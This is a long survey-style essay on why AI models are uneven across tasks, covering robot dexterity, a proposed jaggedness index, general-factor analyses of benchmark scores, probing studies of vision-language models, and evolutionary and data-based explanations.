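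Even this doesn't fully separate perception from control. A model may see well enough to find a chair but not to judge the last few centimetres, and a robot that misses for that reason looks just like one with poor control. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five models, with no extra training, on tasks that require some common sense about objects, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Models with quite different designs mostly failed in the same ways, which points to a shared cause, perhaps the kind of data they learn from, more than to a flaw in any one design.

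Another useful test would be to have a skilled person operate the same robot using only its camera views. If the person succeeded nearly every time, the hardware and camera views would be good enough, and the robot's failures would be due to the model.

### The dispute over dexterity

Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and who now sells wheeled warehouse robots, thinks robots struggle with everyday physical tasks because they lack a sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

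Brooks argues that more video will not make robots dexterous, because video does not record touch. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had already spent decades learning to record and transmit them in forms that kept what people need. Nobody has done this for touch. He also suspects that current robots learn the wrong thing, since they go straight from what they sense to an action, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

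The companies see the problem as a shortage of data. Figure's *Introducing Index* has a section headed "Generalization is a Data Problem", and Physical Intelligence interprets Moravec's paradox similarly, saying that people write down what they know about mathematics but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan. Figure's best evidence, besides the 30 homes, comes from four models trained on increasing amounts of Index, the largest amount eight times the smallest. The error in predicting movements fell so regularly with each doubling of the data that the company could forecast the error at the largest amount from the errors at the smaller ones. But nobody knows how much further this prediction error must fall before a robot makes the bed nine times out of ten.

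Johansson's experiment supports Brooks's argument less clearly than Brooks suggests. The woman did light the match, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand. Physical Intelligence's robot used a key without any force sensing, a task Brooks had listed as an example of how far robots had to go. But this result doesn't answer his complaint that robot hands do one task in a video and don't generalise, because the robot may be able to open only one lock.

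Figure's trial answers it for three chores, but those chores depend little on touch. Holson had pointed out that folding towels requires no feeling in the fingers and that a precision of 1 to 3 cm is enough. Figure's rule for the corners of a towel was one inch, or 2.5 cm. The trial is good evidence that more data helps robots cope with new rooms, but it hardly tests Brooks's claim about touch. Buttoning unfamiliar shirts in unfamiliar homes would be a better test. Figure may partly agree with him, since *Introducing Helix 02* lists fingertip touch sensors among the robot's new hardware. Running the same trial with those sensors switched on and off would show how much they contribute.

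## Statistics across many tests

Each of the trials so far covers one kind of task, often one that researchers chose because models were bad at it, so together they don't show how uneven a model is overall. Measuring that requires putting the results of many tests on one scale. Some researchers have done this by comparing models with people, and others by comparing models with each other. Their conclusions seem to conflict, because comparisons with people can show large gaps between a model's abilities, while in comparisons between models a single number predicts most of a model's scores.

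### The jaggedness index

A score of 13.2 out of 15 in mathematics can't be compared directly with 41% on a set of puzzles. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore convert each score into a distance from the human average, measured in human standard deviations. (The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) If a model scores xᵢ on task *i*, where people average μᵢ with a standard deviation of σᵢ, its relative score is

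zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

A computer may be thousands of standard deviations ahead of people at multiplication, and one such value would swamp all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the values at a limit *C*, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped values across the model's *N* tasks:

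J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ],

where z̄ is their mean. It can range from 0 to *C*.

The worked example uses AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-1. The human standard deviation on AIME is 3.5 points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's relative score is (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, the standard deviation is 22.8 percentage points, so the relative score is (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two relative scores.

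| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less uneven, because it gained about 1.5 standard deviations in visual reasoning and only 0.3 in mathematics.

Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to illustrate the method and leave measuring real profiles to later research. Nobody seems to have published the index for a broad set of tasks yet.

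### How the inputs change the result

The choice of tasks strongly affects the index. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile contained nine mathematics tests, all with a relative score of 1.99, and one set of grid puzzles at −1.02. Its index would be 0.90, about the same as its successor's in the table, even though the model hadn't changed. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds of task list: the ten to twenty broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, practical skills (a European database lists about 14,000), and the work that people give to AI systems. A model could easily look even on one list and uneven on another.

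The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. If the models had been compared with ordinary adults instead of AIME's strong test-takers, both would probably have exceeded the clipping limit of 3 in mathematics, which would have raised their indices from 1.50 and 0.91 to 2.01 and 1.26.

Clipping can hide large differences between models on tasks that everyone can do. The sixteen adults who took BabyVision made no mistakes at counting blocks, so the human standard deviation was zero. The formula then gives minus infinity for any model that makes a mistake, and clipping turns that into −3. A model that counts 20% of the stacks correctly would get the same value as one that counts 95% correctly. Morris and colleagues mention an alternative based on medians, but its measure of spread would also be zero. This is a serious weakness because people often hardly differ on the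 simple tasks that make uneven models surprising.

Tests also have a maximum score. A perfect result is worth 2.50 standard deviations on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that made no mistakes on either would have an index of 0.47. Claude Opus 5 is probably close to this already, since it scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and would have an index of 0.52 with a perfect AIME score. But it scored only 30.2% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two Gemini models, which reflects a real gain in visual reasoning. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room left to improve in mathematics, so almost any large improvement would have lowered the index.

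Finally, random error makes a model look more uneven than it is. One AIME question is worth 0.29 standard deviations, so a model that was equally good at everything would still get an index above zero by chance. In *AI Cartography*, a statistical analysis of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn that aggregate scores contain a lot of this noise.

### One factor behind most scores

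In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, explains this pattern. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in AI models, treating each model as a test-taker.

Researchers start with a table that has one row per model and one column per test. A common method, principal component analysis, first rescales the columns so that every test has the same average and spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component, and its "share of variance" is the fraction of the table's total variation that it captures. If all the tests separated the models in exactly the same way, the share would be 100%. With ten unrelated tests and very many models, it would be about 10%. Factor analysis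 is a related method that also allows for variation specific to each test.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in models' test scores. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face, removed near-duplicates, and kept 591. On 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge, every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people, and a weaker second factor covered tests of knowledge and reading.

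The correlations are higher than in people partly because the tests were long. Half of them had 300 items or more, so luck had little effect on the scores. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six tests with 52 items or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people. They also point out that none of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and that a narrow set of tests may inflate the general factor. The data therefore left out line tracing, block counting and mental rotation, where models have been weak.

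*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) found that three components captured about 97% of the variance in language models' scores on a range of standard tests. The first reflected general capability, the second reasoning and the third programming.

Epoch AI publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component captured about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. The second gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weight to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that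 scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. The analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

BabyVision scores suggest that the second component is real. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same index on Epoch AI's list (156.2 and 155.6), but without code they scored 49.7% and 14.8% on BabyVision. Across the five models for which Moonshot AI gave scores without code, the correlation between BabyVision and the index is about 0.05. Leaving out Claude raises it to 0.96. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the pattern is consistent with the index predicting visual ability well for most companies' models and badly for Anthropic's.

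*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict with single-factor studies as an example of what happens when a study's models and tests are not representative. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and the right set for AI may be different. Because the shares of variance depend on the models and tests chosen, they can't be compared directly between studies. For example, Ilić and Gignac included separate tests of European and American history, whose scores correlated at 0.97, and each additional test of this kind strengthens whatever the first factor measures.

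### How both findings can be true

A strong general factor might seem to rule out large differences between a model's abilities. It doesn't, as an invented example shows. Three models take a mathematics test and a maze test, with scores in human standard deviations from the human average:

| Model | Mathematics | Mazes | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
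| C | 3 | −1 | 2 |

A model's maze score is always half its mathematics score minus 2.5, so the two tests are perfectly correlated and one component captures 100% of the variance. Yet model C is far better than people at mathematics and worse than average at mazes, and the jaggedness index doubles from A to C.

This is possible because the analysis rescales each test using the average and spread of the models' scores, so the rescaled scores no longer show that every model is below the human average at mazes. The general factor describes how models differ from each other, while the jaggedness index describes how one model's results compare with people's.

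The same point can be made more generally. Suppose a single general ability *g* determines all of a model's scores, so that zᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢg, where aᵢ is the starting level on task *i* and bᵢ is how fast it improves. Ignoring clipping, the index is then given by

J² = Var(a) + 2g Cov(a, b) + g² Var(b),

with the variances and the covariance taken across tasks. If every task improves at the same rate, Var(b) and Cov(a, b) are zero and the index never changes. If the stronger tasks improve faster, as in the example, it rises with *g*. If the weaker tasks improve faster, it falls until they catch up. A single factor is compatible with all three outcomes.

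In practice, scores improve faster on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark that gives the expected score at each value of its general capability index, and some of the curves are much steeper than others. Between the two Gemini models, Epoch AI's index rose from 146.2 to 153.4 while the jaggedness index fell.

A strong general factor can also appear because the table includes only models and no people. Most adults are good at the tasks in BabyVision and would fail almost every olympiad problem, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. If a few hundred adults were added as rows, a single component would probably describe the table much less well.

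### What the general factor might represent

Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

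In a deep world, failures on simple tasks should mostly disappear as models get better in general. In a contingent world, models might remain weak for years at a task that no customer asks for and no benchmark includes. Epoch AI's essay treats Claude as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and Claude did not also become outstanding at mathematics. As a better test, the essay suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether models' scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they don't know what is unusual for it.

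Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that the general factor in such studies largely reflects the number of parameters. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so if a method doesn't account for size, the effect of size looks like an ability. Kearns built a statistical model that allows for measurement error and in which size influences a few abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The dominant factor then disappeared, and the statistical model predicted results on unseen tests better than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

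Size appears to explain only part of the differences between models in Ilić and Gignac's data. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with their general factor, which corresponds to about 29% of the variance in that factor. This figure probably understates the role of scale, because the relationship was curved, with the largest gains below about 10 billion parameters, and because parameter count leaves out the amount of training text.

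Release dates have a similar effect, because a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks produce, but cautions that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured this effect with 19 models and five tests. The first component captured 90% of the variance, and still captured 77% after the part of each score predicted by release date was removed. On these five tests, which were all text-based and covered knowledge, science, mathematics or programming, the general factor therefore reflects more than progress over time.

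### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Both kinds of statistics use labels such as "mathematics" and "visual reasoning", and the labels may be wrong. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. According to Kearns, users care about whether a model can do mathematics, for example when it prepares their taxes, and not about its result on a particular mathematics benchmark.

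In Ilić and Gignac's results, a classification based on theories of human intelligence was a poor guide to which tests correlated for AI models. They had sorted their 12 tests into four abilities, but the statistical model with those four abilities didn't produce a usable solution. HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene, was in the fluid reasoning group with a set of elementary mathematics questions. Its correlation was only 0.45 with those questions, but 0.95 with WinoGrande, a test from the reading group.

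One way to investigate is to damage a model and see which scores fall. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of stored knowledge, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then estimated how much each parameter contributed to answering those questions. For each ability, they set roughly the top 1% of parameters in one part of the network to zero and ran the damaged model on ten well-known benchmarks. They expressed the loss as

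(P − P′) / (P − P₀),

where *P* is the original score, *P′* the score after the damage and *P₀* the score from guessing. If a model falls from 65% to 45% on a test with four options per question, the result is (65 − 45)/(65 − 25) = 0.5, meaning that it lost half of what it could do beyond guessing.

Every benchmark depended on several abilities. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depended most on recalling knowledge and understanding how the things in a text relate to each other, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. Switching off parameters sometimes raised the score. These results come from models with only about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the method is crude because the same parameters may serve several purposes. A fall on GSM8K after the removal of "knowledge" might mean that the model could no longer recall what a dozen is. Still, the finding is a reason not to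 treat a high GSM8K score as proof that a model is especially strong at mathematical reasoning.

The available tests also cover a narrow range of abilities. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) divided cognition into 14 domains with 91 subskills and sorted 15,934 research papers on language models by the abilities they studied. Understanding the meaning of language accounted for 22.3% of the papers and reasoning for 21.3%, while six of the domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. A jaggedness index or a general factor calculated from popular benchmarks would mostly describe the well-studied domains. Fang and colleagues' list could serve as a more balanced set of tasks, but they derived it from research on people and haven't tested whether the abilities depend on each other in models as they propose.

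### Change across model generations

Krakauer provides the closest thing to a measured trend. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, using four tests:

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

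He interprets the fall since early 2024 as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, with reasoning models such as o1 gaining a lead in difficult mathematics and science, but says the samples are too small to confirm this. The last figure in particular means very little, because with four models and four tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were completely unrelated.

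Saturation may also have contributed to the fall. When most models score near the top of a test, the small differences left between them depend more on luck and on errors in the test, so the test correlates less with others. Three of Krakauer's four tests, MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, were nearly saturated by late 2024. When he instead added the models one at a time in order of release and kept the old ones in the sample, the share stayed above 90% throughout. But the old models are so much weaker than the new ones that including them would hide most of any recent specialisation.

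Even a reliable fall in the general factor would show only that companies' models had become more different from each other, not that they had become more uneven compared with people. The only published change in the jaggedness index seems to be the drop between the two Gemini models on two tests.

A better study would test several generations of models in the same way, on many tasks that leave room for improvement and have a known spread of human scores. The children's data that Tan and colleagues used would be a good starting point, with harder items in place of the arithmetic.

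## Experiments on why models fail at simple tasks

A test score can show that a model is bad at tracing lines, but not why. One way to investigate is probing, in which researchers record the vectors that the model computes at some stage and check whether a simple program, the probe, can work out the right answer from them. If it can, the necessary information reached at least that stage. The model may still not use that information, so probing alone can't identify the cause of an error. To do that, researchers have to change something, such as the vectors, the training or the picture, and see whether the model's answers change.

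### Where visual detail disappears

A picture passes through the vision encoder, a small connecting layer, and then the many layers of the language model. Detail could be lost at any of these stages. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) describes an early attempt to find out where this happens, using two small open models and two tasks, one about a pair of circles and the other about a line chart. Probes found the information needed for both tasks both before and after the connecting layer, although the models answered badly. The paper concludes that the language model receives the detail but fails to turn it into a correct answer.

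In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with a more demanding picture. The model sees a grid of coloured squares and a key, such as white = 0 and red = 1, and has to write out the whole grid as numbers. With three colours, guessing gets about 33% of the squares right. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, got 35% on a 12×12 grid, while a probe on its vision encoder got 100% on a 32×32 grid, which has seven times as many squares.

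The accuracy of commercial models also dropped abruptly as the grids grew. GPT-5-mini copied 97.3% of the 6×6 grids without a mistake but none of the 9×9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash copied 69.7% of the 12×12 grids without a mistake but none of the 20×20 grids, though it still got 87.8% of the individual squares right at that size. Zhang and colleagues probed only open models, so it is uncertain whether the commercial ones failed for the same reason.

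As in the counting experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the probe was trained for the task. The model also has to write 144 numbers in the right order for a 12×12 grid. The open models tended to get worse further right and down the grid, possibly because they lost track of their position, so some of the errors may come from writing out the answer rather than from processing the image. Either way, the problem seems to arise after the encoder. Qwen3-VL-32B has the same type of encoder as the 8B version but a larger language model, and it got 62% of the squares right on a 12×12 grid.

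Encoders do lose some detail. They divide the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and on a 64×64 grid each patch contains four squares. On that grid, the probes recovered only 55% of the squares from Qwen's encoder and 69% from the encoder of InternVL3.5-8B, another open model. This loss may partly explain why enlarging BabyVision's pictures helped Kimi K3 so much, since enlargement spreads small details over more patches.

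*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information about the outlines of objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers, becoming more complete than what the language model received, and then drops steeply. The drop isn't necessarily a fault, because the last layers have to produce the next word rather than preserve the picture. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a clearer loss with charts. Probes read the exact positions of points perfectly from three models' encoders, but less well from their language models.

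These studies show what information is present but not whether it affects the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested its effect by exchanging internal states in three models. Probes could read the evidence for the right answer in the middle layers, but exchanging states there had little effect on the answer. Only exchanges in the late layers changed it. The late-layer result is unsurprising because the model computes its output from the last state. The small effect of the earlier exchanges is more informative.

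Zhou and colleagues also blurred the pictures in 12 benchmarks step by step. A substantial share of the answers stayed the same at every level of blur and were still scored as correct, so a good benchmark score doesn't prove that a model used the details.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines more cases in which the answer stays the same when the picture changes. On 83 examples where Qwen3-VL's answers had barely changed when the image was altered, probes on the encoders of six models could still tell altered pictures from originals 72% to 79% of the time. The paper attributes the insensitivity to a failure to pass this information on. The result is weaker evidence than the grid experiment, because guessing would be right 50% of the time and detecting that a picture has changed is easier than knowing what the change means for the answer.

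The language model can also make up for poor visual input. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked some of the attention in three models. Attention lets tokens draw information from one another, so the visual vectors then carried less context, but the language model largely recovered the lost performance. The explanation that encoders capture visual information well and language models discard it is therefore too simple.

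### Whether shapes have to become words

Chen and colleagues argue that models fail on BabyVision because they translate a picture into language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever words can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. They call this the verbalisation bottleneck. Their evidence is mostly the models' written reasoning. In one item, Gemini had to choose the piece that fits a gap, described the candidates as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck", and picked the wrong one. But a model that hadn't seen the outline clearly would probably write much the same thing.

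Measurements inside two older LLaVA models give the idea some support. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reports that by the layer where the models settle on an answer, about 82% of the useful information is available only from the word vectors and about 6% only from the picture vectors. The models may still be using the picture, because visual information may have moved into the word vectors by then.

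In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis more directly. A model sees a reference shape and has to find the same shape among four candidates in a second picture. Some shapes are familiar, such as stars and circles, while others are computer-generated squiggles with no name. If models match shapes by name, they should do worse on the squiggles, even when the models' vectors contain enough detail to match them.

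To check the vectors, the researchers compared those for the reference shape with those for each candidate and chose the most similar. Nothing had to be trained for this, so it avoids the main objection to the grid experiment, although the researchers did report whichever layer worked best. They repeated the test with faces of celebrities and strangers, and with parts of objects that do or don't have a common name. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would give 25%:

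| Task | Model's best answers | Comparing vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar shapes | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Strangers | 65.7% | 74.1% |
| Parts with names | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Parts without names | 47.9% | 61.6% |

The results on shapes fit the hypothesis well. The model scored 43 points lower on squiggles than on familiar shapes, while the vector comparison scored only 14 points lower. Reasoning step by step lowered the model's score on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%, as one would expect if the model wrote a poor description of the squiggle and then relied on it.

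Shahgir and colleagues see the same pattern in faces, but their evidence for it is much weaker. This model's answers were 19.5 points worse for strangers than for celebrities, and the vector comparison was 18.7 points worse. Nearly all of the drop is therefore already present in the vectors, and the lack of a name explains little of it.

The researchers then taught models arbitrary names for new shapes. Matching improved substantially, so having a name does help. But models trained directly on the matching task did better still, and their internal vectors were less word-like than those of the models that had learned names. Relying on words therefore seems to be a habit that models learn in ordinary training and can unlearn. An earlier paper, *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024), similarly found that its models had the information needed to classify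 pictures but couldn't express it, and that adding classification examples to their training helped.

This is some evidence against Chen and colleagues' suggestion that progress may require new designs that don't force visual information through a language bottleneck. However, the models were small, and matching squiggles is simpler than most BabyVision tasks.

### Drawing the answer, and training on similar puzzles

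If words are the obstacle, a system that can answer by drawing should have an advantage. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 BabyVision questions for image generators, which had to mark the answer on the picture by circling an option or tracing a route. The best system, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, GPT-Image-1.5 got 9.8% and Qwen-Image-Edit got 4.8%. (The 18.3% may be a little low. When people graded one set of Nano Banana Pro's drawings, they accepted 26.8%, and the automatic grader accepted 25% of the same set.)

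These scores aren't comparable with those on the main test because the questions, systems and grading all differ. Drawing should help most with mazes and tangled lines, but none of the three image generators solved any of these, so removing the need for words was not enough. The experiment doesn't refute the hypothesis, though, because an image generator may be unable to draw a line exactly where it should go.

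Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with verifiable rewards to try to improve it, using 1,400 new BabyVision-style puzzles over about three days. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Visual tracking was the only one of the four task groups that didn't improve, falling from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues think this is because the training mainly encourages longer reasoning in words, which helps least with following a line.

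The details only weakly support that explanation. The test has 83 tracking items, so the fall in the tracking score is about one item. The score on rotation patterns also fell, from 40% to 26.7%, even though Chen and colleagues say models can partly solve rotation tasks with verbal rules. There are only ten rotation items, so that fall may also be due to chance.

Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B differed by 37 points without code, so the small overall gain is not evidence of a fixed limit. The published scores don't show which change between the two models caused the difference.

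### Keeping objects apart

A red circle beside a blue square has the same colours and shapes as a blue circle beside a red square. To tell the two pictures apart, a viewer has to track which colour belongs to which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. Campbell and colleagues argued in 2024 that it explains many failures of multimodal models on tasks involving several objects, including miscounting.

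Campbell and colleagues borrowed a method from research on human vision. A single red shape among green ones is easy to find, however many there are. It is harder to find a target that differs from the rest only in its combination of features, such as a red circle among red squares and green circles. On these harder searches, the models' accuracy fell as the number of objects grew. They compared this to the mistakes people make when they see a picture only briefly. The experiment varied the pictures, not the models' inner workings, so it shows that the errors fit the pattern a binding failure would produce, but other causes might produce the same pattern.

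Two later experiments bear on this question, although neither was designed to test binding. To copy a coloured grid, a model has to match each colour with a position. *Grid2Matrix* uses probes to show that encoders preserve these pairings, which is fairly easy because each patch has its own vector. Any mix-up in that task therefore probably happens later, when the language model has to use many patches at once. In the counting experiment by Zhan and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next failed when objects had to share visual tokens. This looks like a binding failure, although the encoder's output still held the right number. A more direct test would swap the model's internal information about two objects' colours and check whether its description changes to match.

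### Common and rare versions of a task

Another explanation is that models do better on common answers and tasks because they learn by predicting text. GPT-4 was more likely to count a list correctly if it had 30 items than if it had 29, a number people write less often. It was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which is no harder but has no common use. Researchers call such effects "embers of autoregression", after the term for predicting text one token at a time.

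This comparison is useful because both versions require the same steps. But it varies the question rather than the training data, and common tasks may also have more explanations and worked examples online, so frequency alone might not explain the effect.

Training models to reason reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better than earlier models on rare versions of these tasks, but it still did worse when the right output was improbable text. How much of the effect remains in late-2026 models is uncertain.

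*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes tests of whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Models do well on examples that resemble their training data, but their scores drop quickly on other kinds.

### A model trained on one puzzle

The effect of training data is easier to study in a small model whose data are fully known. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained such a model from scratch on only the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4×4 grid until they are in order. The model has the same basic architecture as ChatGPT.

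Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a string of tokens. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, including the gap. Each token after that gives the tile that slides into the gap, until a full stop marks the puzzle as solved. If only tile 15 is out of place, one square to the right of where it belongs, the solution is "15" followed by a full stop.

An ordinary program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next token in these solutions. Bhatia then gave it 3,000 new boards. It made exactly the same moves as the program on 2,996, solved two in a different way and failed on two. The model can't have done this from memory, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

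The model nevertheless failed on a board one move from its solution. It made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. Given a board that was already solved, it should have produced a full stop at once, but it kept making moves and failed in the same way. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a training set of a million boards probably contained none. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect on the kinds of boards common in training but fell sharply on easier ones. Bhatia points out that people, by contrast, are more likely to fail on harder boards.

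Every solution in the model's training data included a final move, but always after a long series of other moves, never directly after the starting board. The model learned to finish long solutions, but it still couldn't solve an easy puzzle that needed only that final move.

If missing data are the cause, a model should be able to solve easy boards once some are added to its training data. Even so, the result wouldn't carry over directly to chatbots, because few simple tasks can be missing altogether from their varied training data, and chatbots can often apply what they learned from one task to another. But Bhatia's model does show that a model can be nearly perfect on hard cases without any ability on the easiest ones.

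### Explanations drawn from the errors alone

Many explanations of why models fail at simple tasks come from reading their mistakes rather than from experiments. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on ARC Prize's review of 160 ARC-AGI-3 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often mistook an unfamiliar game for a famous one. GPT-5.5 thought a game about key combinations might be Breakout, with a paddle and a ball. An experiment could test whether the resemblance caused the failure by keeping the game's rules but redrawing it so that it no longer looked like Breakout.

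The most common error in the review was a failure to combine observations. By its sixth step in one game, Opus had identified that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. The test harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. If it did the same to these earlier models, it may have caused some of these failures, so they don't necessarily show that Opus can't form a picture of how a game works.

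Broader explanations are harder to check. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists several that other researchers have proposed for weak working memory and similar problems. They include attention that spreads too thinly over a complex task and training that rewards predicting text over careful reasoning. Either could account for almost any mistake, so neither explains much until someone derives a specific prediction from it.

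The best-supported cause is that models fail to use visual detail they already have, because swapping internal states and retraining each changed the answers of open models. The verbalisation hypothesis has similar support for matching unnamed shapes, but for line tracing and block counting it rests mainly on descriptions of errors. Bhatia's puzzle is a clear example of a gap that matches missing training data. The evidence on frequency in large models is indirect because it comes from changing the questions, and the evidence for binding is indirect because it depends on how errors vary with the picture.

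## Explanations from evolution, data and training incentives

Researchers used the experiments above to look for causes in particular models. Researchers have also proposed broader explanations for the whole pattern, including why computers mastered algebra before they could clear a table. The best-known explanations involve evolution, missing data, whether a program can check the answers, and what developers choose to work on. Some researchers also argue that AI systems lack a proper model of the world. These explanations overlap considerably, but they don't all imply that the same gaps will close first.

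### Old skills and new ones

Moravec explained his paradox by natural selection. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is a "new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. His argument has three steps:

1. The longer natural selection has worked on a skill, the more refined the brain's machinery for it is, and the harder that machinery is to reproduce.
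2. People use the old machinery without noticing it, so the old skills feel easy.
3. Skills that feel easy are therefore often hard to build into a machine, while skills that feel hard may not be.

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and the founder of AMI Labs, agrees with part of this. In a conversation published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that human intelligence is specialised rather than general. If it were general, he argues, a $30 gadget couldn't beat people at chess.

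Some recent results also fit. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on the small tasks that economists use in experiments on effort. The models got every addition problem right but did badly at counting zeros, which demands less of people. They also struggled with sudoku, though most people don't find that easy either. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how long people took to solve puzzles with how many reasoning tokens models used. Arithmetic was the hardest kind of puzzle for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

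Within each kind of puzzle, however, the puzzles that were harder for people were mostly harder for models too, as with mazes. The average correlations between human and model difficulty ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, about as high as those between one model and another. Moravec's rule can therefore at best hold for comparisons between kinds of task.

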